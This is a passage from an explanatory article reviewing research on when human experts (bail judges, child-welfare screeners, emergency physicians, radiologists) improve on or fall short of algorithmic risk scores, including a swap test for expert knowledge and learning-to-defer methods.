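Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. The published version (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) gives the same shares in its abstract. The working paper estimates that following the algorithm at the same release rates would prevent around 300 offences a year.

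Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. Whatever share it released, a lottery would have a misconduct rate of 14.7% because it would pick a typical group, compared with 15.9% for the defendants judges released. Judges followed the algorithm in 82% of cases, so these judges' overrides must have cancelled out everything they gained by following it.

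But there was little to cancel, because the algorithm's rate at its own cut-off was 13.8%, less than a percentage point better than the lottery's. The comparison with the lottery is also much less certain than the one with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90% figure, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

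Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the city's misconduct rate among released defendants. The number of incidents would still rise. For every 100 defendants, judges release 83, of whom about 13 commit misconduct. If all 100 went free, about 15 would. Whether freeing the other 17 is worth about two more incidents is a question of values. The researchers put the benefit of freeing them at $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits.

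A judge can do worse than the algorithm even if her overrides are informative. Suppose that, if released, 14% of defendants with a release recommendation would commit misconduct, as would 30% of those with a detention recommendation. She jails some people from the first group whose risk is 20% and releases an equal number from the second whose risk is 25%. The people she jails are riskier than their group's average and the people she releases are safer than theirs, so both kinds of override are evidence that the recommendation was wrong. But with each pair of overrides she jails someone with a 20% risk and frees someone with a 25% risk, so misconduct goes up.

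### What set the better judges apart

The researchers split the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's on average, and the second group's was 1.5 points lower. These differences weren't just luck, because judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after a correction for noise.

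Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court couldn't identify its better judges by counting overrides. (Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring managers in which those who overrode more often made worse hires.) Judges' experience, gender, race, party, law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't predict their performance either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that estimate has a standard error of 12 points.

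The two groups also responded similarly to the facts the algorithm used. The researchers trained a program to imitate each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The two imitations performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. Whatever else influenced the judges therefore improved the better group's decisions and worsened the other group's.

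The reports on the defendants give some idea of how better and worse judges differed. Worse judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by an officer for an aggravating factor, although both predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to impose cash bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors, mainly race.

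Better judges also set different conditions, which makes their success harder to interpret. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, while worse judges relied more on cash bail. If drug treatment prevents misconduct, then when a judge orders it, her defendants will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than the algorithm at predicting who is risky. Her discretion would still be useful, but the lower rate wouldn't be evidence that she had spotted errors in the risk score.

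Judges' reactions to other people's crimes are the clearest example of their responding to irrelevant facts. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case was almost no help in assessing the next defendant. Even so, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Most of the additional people detained were rated low risk by the algorithm. Misconduct among those released fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the standard error was 2.5 points, so a real improvement is still possible.

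### Testing the assumptions

The method depends on extending a straight line to cases where no judge released everyone. Fitting a curve instead lowers the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants from 14.7% to 13.5%, which makes the judges look worse. In another test, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best-case and worst-case guesses beyond that, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge generally released everyone, so those estimates require little extrapolation.

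A harder problem is that judges may care about things other than misconduct. A judge might, for example, accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. The researchers repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, only new arrests, and only violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

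These tests can only detect aims that relate to something in the data. Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only person looking after two small children. The law here doesn't allow that reason, though many people would think it a good one, and in the study the release looks the same as a bad prediction. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have such aims, the results show only that they did worse by the legal standard. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of a new crime, because arrests depend on where police look as well as on what the defendant does.

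The algorithm was a fairly simple points system. When the judges are compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning program trained on the same facts, the estimated share who did worse rises to 95%.

### The cost of departing from a recommendation

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured what an algorithm adds to a judge's decisions, the reverse of what the study in the mid-Atlantic city measures. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

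The printout made little difference in the first 1,891 cases. The judge released defendants on a signed promise to return, without payment, in about 74% of cases with the printout (705 of 948) and 75% without it (705 of 943). There were hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. These results cover only the first year of a trial that assigned cases for about thirty months, so the complete data could change them.

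Adherence can therefore overstate a tool's influence. In Dane County, the nearly equal totals suggest that the judge would often have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. To measure that influence, a court needs cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation.

Recommendations had a much larger effect in Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a law that took effect there in June 2011. Officers could already tell judges over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law kept the same risk calculation but added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

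Judges already had the risk information, so this recommendation should have had little effect if recommendations matter only by informing judges about risk. To test this, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, which fell between 13 and 14 on a 24-point scale. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely than those just above it to get bail without a payment. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is nearly 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants just above the line got bail without a payment.

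Some of that increase may have come from the risk levels, because the law also required officers to mention them in every case. Albright estimates that judges had already used them about 80% of the time. Adjusting for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 points from a base of 66%.

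Albright argues that recommendations to release changed judges' decisions by letting them share the blame with the legislature. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public and she may lose an election over it, whereas nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have behaved well. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that judges saw the recommendation as an instruction from lawmakers and mostly followed it. The recommendation also had more room to change decisions in Kentucky than in Dane County, because only 32% of Kentucky defendants had been getting lenient bail and the law recommended it for 90%.

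Fear of blame might also explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after an unrelated violent case. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that such cases may draw public attention to lenient judges and make releasing defendants riskier for those judges.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model in which a judge or doctor may treat the recommendation as the default and be reluctant to depart from it, for instance because she fears the consequences. A recommendation can therefore change what she prefers as well as what she believes.

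The earlier rule for when an override pays shows what this could do to private information. Suppose overriding a correct recommendation costs *a*, following a wrong one costs *b*, and any override costs the judge an extra *c* in blame or trouble. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, she will override only when

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*).

With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, an extra burden of 0.4 on overriding raises the threshold from 50% to 70%. A judge who knows something that makes the recommendation 60% likely to be wrong will now follow it anyway, and the log will not record what she knew. The remaining overrides are stronger evidence of error, but the court can infer less from a case without one.

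A deterrent like this could still improve decisions in a court where most judges override badly, because it would stop many of their mistakes. It would also stop some of the good overrides by the best tenth of judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, the deterrent to releasing someone against the algorithm's advice can't have been very strong, since judges did so in more than half of the cases where it recommended jail.

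### Race and overrides

In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants jailed against the algorithm's advice were more often non-white than those released in line with it, but they also had more prior arrests and convictions, so this difference alone doesn't show bias. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. For about a third of the judges, this gap was smaller than it would be under the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have been trading accuracy for fairness. But after an unrelated violent case, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

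Kentucky's recommendation created a racial gap in lenient bail. Albright (2024), an earlier draft of the Kentucky study, found that Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates before the law. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

Most of the racial difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. Kentucky judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A judge could therefore treat Black and white defendants alike and still contribute to the statewide gap by overriding the recommendation more often than judges in whiter counties.

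## Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

The bail judges overrode an algorithm that was working as designed, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-protection staff wrong risk scores for more than two years. Researchers later calculated the scores staff should have seen, so they could check whether staff had departed from the displayed score in the right cases.

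The county runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Staff either screen a call in, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items in the county's records into one number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, in which one statistical model estimated the chance that the child would be placed outside the home and another estimated the chance of a further report about the child. Both models used records of earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected with the call.

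The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest one. If one child scored 9 and 12 on the two models and a sibling scored 15 and 17, staff saw 17. When any child's placement score reached 18, the tool also flagged the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still screen out the call if a supervisor approved.

### How the fault changed the scores

The tool looked up a family's records at the time of the call, and the database often returned zero when the true figure was higher. A family with six earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. Some of the other differences were harmless, for example when staff later identified a different adult as the alleged abuser. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the screeners didn't know about it.

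In 2022 Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova followed their first study with a fuller analysis under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It gives counts for 10,946 calls from the tool's first 17 months. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most of the errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points, but even a small error near the cut-off could remove a flag.

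| | Tool displayed a flag | Tool displayed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not call for one | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault prevented more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared and created very few false ones. The evidence is therefore much better on how staff handled scores that were too low than on how they handled scores that were too high.

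### Decisions on calls with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues used records from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which calls to screen in. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these decisions. The agency accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated in that range.

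Staff screened in calls whose scores were too high about as often as calls that had correctly received the same scores, except in the highest range, where they screened in fewer of the overestimated calls. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that inflated scores may be harder to spot, or that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

The mistakenly flagged calls may be too few to show whether staff caught the tool's errors. Staff screened in 66% of all flagged calls but 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though screening out any flagged call required a supervisor's approval. The later analysis found only 41 mistaken flags. If the 57% comes from about that many calls, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for all flagged calls.

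Fogliato and colleagues also compared the mistakenly flagged calls with unflagged calls of similar corrected risk. Staff seemed more likely to screen in the flagged calls, and investigations of those calls seemed less likely to lead to services. Automation bias would produce this pattern, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Both comparisons could be right if staff partly discounted the false flags but still gave them too much weight.

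A worker who read the family's records but never looked at the score would also have screened in more of the underestimated calls. The 60% and 30% figures therefore show that staff had other evidence and used it, but not that anyone noticed a wrong score. Whether staff needed to notice depends partly on when they saw the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners made a recommendation before running the tool, and that a supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the score and made the final decision. In other descriptions of the same office, screeners consult the score first.

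Staff decisions changed when the tool arrived. Staff screened in 71% of calls whose corrected score warranted a flag, up from 58% before the tool, and screened in fewer low- and moderate-risk calls. But the later analysis found that they screened in these high-risk calls at the same rate whether or not the flag had appeared, so the flag itself can't explain the increase. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these calls still had fairly high displayed scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to a family's history in general.

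### Why staff could make up for the fault

The staff had access to the same databases that the tool drew on. When the tool counted zero earlier reports, a screener who opened the family's file could see all six, so the fault left screeners with information that the tool lacked. Like the professor's broken leg, an earlier report is a definite fact whose importance anyone can recognise. Screeners also had the caller's account and much more time than a bail hearing allows. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report.

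De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that training also mattered. Many screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. People hired later might depend more on the score.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by sorting 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool arrived; 16 juniors, who had started after it arrived; and 49 temporary or occasional workers. Juniors did follow the score slightly more closely. After adjusting for the supervisor, the month and the details of the call, each additional point on the displayed score was associated with an increase of 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior screened the call in, compared with 0.8 for a senior.

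But juniors made up for the fault just as well. Among unflagged calls with the same displayed score and similar details, seniors were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a call if its score was too low than if it was correct, compared with 15 points for juniors and 14 for temporary workers. So workers don't seem to have needed to learn the job without the score, and access to the records is the better explanation. Experience could still have helped through the supervisors, who reviewed everyone's recommendations.

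The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, because a screener would have seen "earlier reports: 0" beside a thick file. The list might also have made things worse if screeners had trusted it and stopped opening the file.

### Correcting a fault and beating a sound score

In most of these comparisons, staff count as right when they agree with the score the algorithm would have produced from accurate data. This is a good test of whether people can protect a decision from bad inputs, but it can't show whether they would improve on a tool that was working properly.

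Investigation results provide a partly independent check, but they are selective labels too, since they exist only for calls that staff screened in. Accepting a family for services is also the agency's decision and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

The study is also retrospective, and the scoring errors weren't random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case, so the underestimated families differed from the others in more than their scores. They were riskier than even the corrected score implied. Among calls with the same corrected score and similar allegations, the odds that staff would screen a call in were 1.7 times as high if its displayed score had been too low. Once staff had screened such a call in, the odds that the agency would offer services or reopen an old case were 2.8 times as high. This hints that staff knew something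 that even the corrected score missed, though the data can't show what it was.

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was more accurate than the staff on the outcomes it was trained to predict. This fits the bail results, where most judges did worse than a working algorithm. A person can see that a file contains six reports and still misjudge how much they should raise the risk.

Investigations did become more productive after the tool arrived. The share of investigated calls that led to services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that staff connected to an existing open case rose from 19% to 23%. The county also commissioned Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. Their report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision to screen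 out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By these measures, accuracy rose for children whom staff screened in and may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. The second measure is weak because a child can be in danger for two months without anyone calling.

### Race and the staff's discretion

Staff narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates that the algorithm alone would have produced. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that if the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls, a gap of 15 percentage points. The actual rates were 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Cheng and colleagues, using slightly later data and comparing Black children with white children, put the gap at 20 points for the algorithm alone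 and 9 points for staff using it.

Staff responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, so uneven adherence, which widened the racial gap in Kentucky, doesn't explain the difference here. The gap was smaller because staff also considered other things. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. Leaving out the additional Black children whom the algorithm would have selected harmed them if they were in danger, but spared their families an investigation if they weren't.

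Because of the fault, an auditor who saw only the displayed scores and the decisions could also have mistaken reasonable corrections by staff for discrimination. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, among calls with the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in those about Black children. But the fault had more often produced scores too low for Black children and too high for white children. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference fell to 0.2 points.

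Researchers disagree about whether introducing the tool changed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan instead compared how trends changed across groups and concluded that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening (*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2023). Two of the three were on the team that built the tool.

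### What the staff were trying to decide

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. How much the staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family's circumstances, what they thought the tool was good at, and how much pressure they felt from the organisation to follow it. They also knew that the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. After five years, the tool was still a source of tension for many of them.

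The first version predicted events over the following two years, while screeners may be more concerned with whether a child is in danger now. A child can be at low long-term risk and still be in immediate danger, so some overrides didn't imply that the score was wrong. Similarly, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a screener may fully trust a high score and still screen the call out because a colleague investigated the family recently.

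Staff had a three-hour training session before the tool went live, but they had to work out much of its behaviour for themselves. The 2023 paper *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes research in which screeners said they had little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and played a "game" together to learn more about it. Their doubts may have helped them while the scores were wrong, but could also lead staff to discount a correct score.

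In late 2018, the county replaced the first version with one that used a different target outcome, different data and a new display. The new version dropped public benefits as an input and added birth records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2023) links a later version, together with the policy changes around it, to better accuracy over 180 days for both Black and white children. It also links them to generally smaller racial differences, though some remained.

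The county still uses the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A more technical account from the department (2024) defines the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A child can suffer harm without a judge hearing of it, so a screener who overrides a low score may be right that the child will be harmed, even if the tool correctly predicts that no judge will order a removal.

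## Emergency physicians and a test for knowledge the score lacks

The screeners in Allegheny County had evidence that was missing from the displayed score, but researchers could show this only because the software had failed and they could calculate the correct score. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test that doesn't depend on such a failure. It checks whether people's decisions contain information about the outcome that isn't in the data an algorithm can use. They applied it to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding.

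Upper gastrointestinal bleeding can be minor or fatal, and the examinations that locate it are invasive and expensive. Physicians can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: blood urea, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score doesn't include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask whether the patient takes them.

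### How the swap test works

Write *X* for the nine recorded features, *Y* for the outcome (1 if it was bad) and *Ŷ* for the physician's decision (1 if she admitted the patient). The null hypothesis is

*H*₀: *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*,

which means that the outcome and the decision are independent once the features are known. Among patients with identical features, those whom physicians admit are then no more likely to have a bad outcome than those they send home. If so, exchanging the decisions for two such patients should make no systematic difference to how well decisions fit outcomes. The test has four steps:

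1. Pair up patients whose features match, using each patient only once.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions and leave the outcomes alone.
3. Count the mistakes in the shuffled data, meaning patients admitted unnecessarily and patients wrongly sent home.
4. Repeat this many times and work out how often the shuffled data contain fewer mistakes than the real data, settling ties at random.

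If that almost never happens, luck is a poor explanation for how well the real decisions fit the outcomes, and the researchers reject the null hypothesis.

Most pairs have no effect on the result. Swapping changes nothing if the physicians admitted both patients, or if both patients had the same outcome. Suppose there are eight pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ, and in seven of them the physicians admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. Under the null hypothesis each pair is a coin toss. There are 256 equally likely results, of which eight have exactly seven correct matches and one has all eight, so chance would do as well or better with probability 9/256, or about 3.5%. (Settling ties at random, as the published test does, lowers this to about 2%.)

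Swapping one of these pairs either creates one unnecessary admission and one wrong discharge or removes one of each. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send home a patient in danger than to admit one who is fine.

### What the physicians knew

The study covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. A bad outcome meant the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules for admitting everyone above a given score.

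| Who decides | Patients admitted | Share of bad outcomes admitted | Share of other patients sent home | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Alur and colleagues call the score arguably more accurate than the physicians, but this depends on the cut-off. The most accurate rule would send home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome. A rule that admits everyone who scores above 0 is about as cautious as the physicians and does no better than they do.

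The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features. In 44 of these pairs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed between the two patients, and the physicians had matched the decisions to the right patients in 42. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffled datasets did better, and 44 coin tosses would give at least 42 heads about once in 18 billion tries. The physicians could apparently distinguish patients who were identical in all nine features. No algorithm limited to those features can do this.

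Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's can miss knowledge that only the expert has. In one of the paper's simulations, an expert knows two facts that affect the outcome but uses them crudely, while an algorithm receives only one of them but weights it perfectly. The expert's average squared error is twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33), yet the test detected the expert's extra knowledge in 94% of simulated datasets.

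The hospital result doesn't show what the physicians knew. If their extra knowledge was mostly about which patients took blood thinners, adding that question to the score would remove most of their advantage. The evidence also comes from only 88 patients, half of whom went home. We can learn little from it about the many pairs in which physicians admitted both patients.

### Where the test can mislead

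The score sorts measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, so two patients in the same bands can have different readings, which the physician sees. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the raw readings. No two patients matched exactly, so they used the 1,000 closest pairs, and the physicians were right in 36 of the 42 pairs that counted. This makes it unlikely that the banding explains the whole result.

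Inexact pairs bring a different problem. If one patient's blood pressure is slightly lower and the physician admits her for that reason, the decision may match the outcome without any private information. Such small differences add up over many pairs. Let ε be the most that the chance of the observed arrangement in any pair can differ from one-half under the null hypothesis. With *L* pairs, the risk of a false alarm can then rise by up to

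1 − (1 − ε)^*L*.

If ε is 0.01, that is about 10 percentage points for 10 pairs and 63 for 100. The researchers simulated an expert who had no extra knowledge and set the test to give false alarms 5% of the time. When they paired all 500 cases, however poor the match, the test gave a false alarm every time.

The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. But an admitted patient may get a procedure that she wouldn't have had if sent home. And if a discharged patient starts bleeding again and goes to a hospital outside the system, her discharge counts as correct in the data. Both effects make physicians look better informed than they are. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on procedures, and that this health system is the main one in its region. These facts make the problem smaller, but the data can't show how much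 of the 42-to-2 result the two effects explain.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, proves a general version of this point. When a decision may affect the outcome, records of decisions and outcomes can look the same whether or not advisers use expertise to choose whom to help. The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes on their contacts with students.

A failure to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that physicians know nothing beyond the score. A physician may sense which of two patients is in danger but admit both to the hospital as a precaution, and that pair doesn't count toward the test. There may also be too few pairs that count. In simulations where every pair counted, a test with 25 pairs had an 80% chance of detecting an expert's extra knowledge only if the expert matched about 75% of pairs correctly. With 150 pairs, 60% was enough. At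 the hospital, 44 of 1,000 pairs counted.

Overrides can be informative and still make decisions worse, so rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show that physicians should overrule the score either. To benefit from what physicians know, a hospital has to work out which patients to ask them about.

### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

Exact matches are too rare for this. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by their nine features into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

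Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups. They start with a class of algorithms that someone could realistically use, such as all short decision trees. A group of cases *S* is algorithmically indistinguishable if, for every algorithm *f* in that class,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. The formula means that none of the algorithms is much help in predicting which members of the group will have the outcome. The method then checks whether an expert's predictions are related to the outcomes within each group, and uses her predictions only in the groups where they are.

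Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in such a group are ill. The algorithms can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance, for an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor flags 35 of the ill patients and 15 of the healthy ones. The method can now predict 70% for those she flagged and 30% for the others, which lowers the error to 0.21. Like the surgeons' estimates, her opinion helps as one input to the prediction, even though she is wrong about 30 patients.

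The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms performed about equally well. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists' answers correlated more closely with the truth. The first radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients whom all eight algorithms had wrongly flagged.

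That radiologist also missed 16% of the real collapses. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't, so we can do the same count as in the thousand-case table.

| Who decides on the 148 X-rays | False alarms corrected | Collapses missed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | 97 |
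| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists' objections were informative, because each radiologist was right in 41% to 53% of them, compared with 28% for random objections. But replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would gain one correct answer or lose nine, depending on the radiologist. If missing a collapse is worse than raising a false alarm, the replacement would do harm whichever radiologist was used.

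These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no information the algorithm lacked, and a better algorithm might learn to detect what they saw. Other radiologists' votes determined which answers counted as correct, so some of the apparent skill may also reflect habits the two groups share.

Alur and colleagues used short decision trees to sort the bleeding patients into seven groups. The physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 patients held back for testing. That difference was not statistically significant.

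The researchers then looked at policies that, for each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. One policy leaves a single group to physicians and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes and 53.6% of the others, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the physicians. If 420 of every 1,000 patients have a bad outcome, the policy avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions and wrongly sends home about 10 more people. Alur and colleagues warn that 97.4% falls short of the 99% that guidelines expect. Physicians may also contribute little to this policy, because it is only slightly better than admitting everyone with a score above 2, which catches 97% of bad outcomes and admits 57% of other patients in the full sample.

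### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a program learns from past cases which decisions to make itself and which to hand to a person. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) dates the first such framework to 2018. With one expert, the aim is to minimise

E[(1 − *r*(*X*))(*Y* − *h*(*X*))² + *r*(*X*)((*Y* − *M*)² + *c*)].

Here *h*(*X*) is the model's prediction, *M* is the expert's answer, and *c* is the cost of the expert's time. The rule *r*(*X*) is 1 if the program hands the case to the expert and 0 if it keeps the case. E is the average over all cases. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a version with several experts, each with their own fee.

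The best rule is to hand a case to the expert when the expert's expected error plus the fee is smaller than the model's expected error. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of blurred scans, the expert is wrong on 12%, and the fee is 0.05. The expert's error plus the fee is 0.17, which is less than the model's 0.20, so the expert should get the blurred scans. If the model is wrong on only 5% of clear scans, it should keep those even if the expert never makes a mistake, because the fee alone is as large as the model's error.

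Deferral replaces the model's answer with the expert's, so it requires more of her than the method with indistinguishable groups does. Handing all 148 disputed X-rays to the first radiologist would gain only one correct answer, which isn't worthwhile if the fee per reading is above 0.007 of a correct answer.

Training such a system is difficult because the choice to defer is all-or-nothing, while standard training methods improve a model by small adjustments. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute for the formula. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced the first substitute with a guarantee that, given enough data, minimising it also minimises the original. A simpler two-stage approach trains the model first and then the deferral rule.

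Many of the tests use artificial experts. In one experiment in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the simulated expert was always right, and the system handed over every case when the penalty for doing so was below 0.05. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used real people's labels for photographs, but grouped them into three "experts" and added noise so that each was good at different categories. The program learned to send pictures to the more suitable expert, though real experts' strengths may not divide so neatly.

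The evidence from real doctors is thinner and mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes itself as the first evaluation on real medical images labelled by human experts. On a moderate-sized set of chest X-rays, the classic two-stage method did worse than a new version that can also give the expert the model's guidance along with the case. A 2025 liver study, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, used a related decision model to choose between a program and radiologists. The program was better at early scarring and the radiologists at cirrhosis, and the combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

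Once a deferral system is in use, it generally doesn't learn what the doctors would have said about the cases it keeps. If the doctors get better at those cases, or the patients change, the system may go on keeping cases it should hand over.

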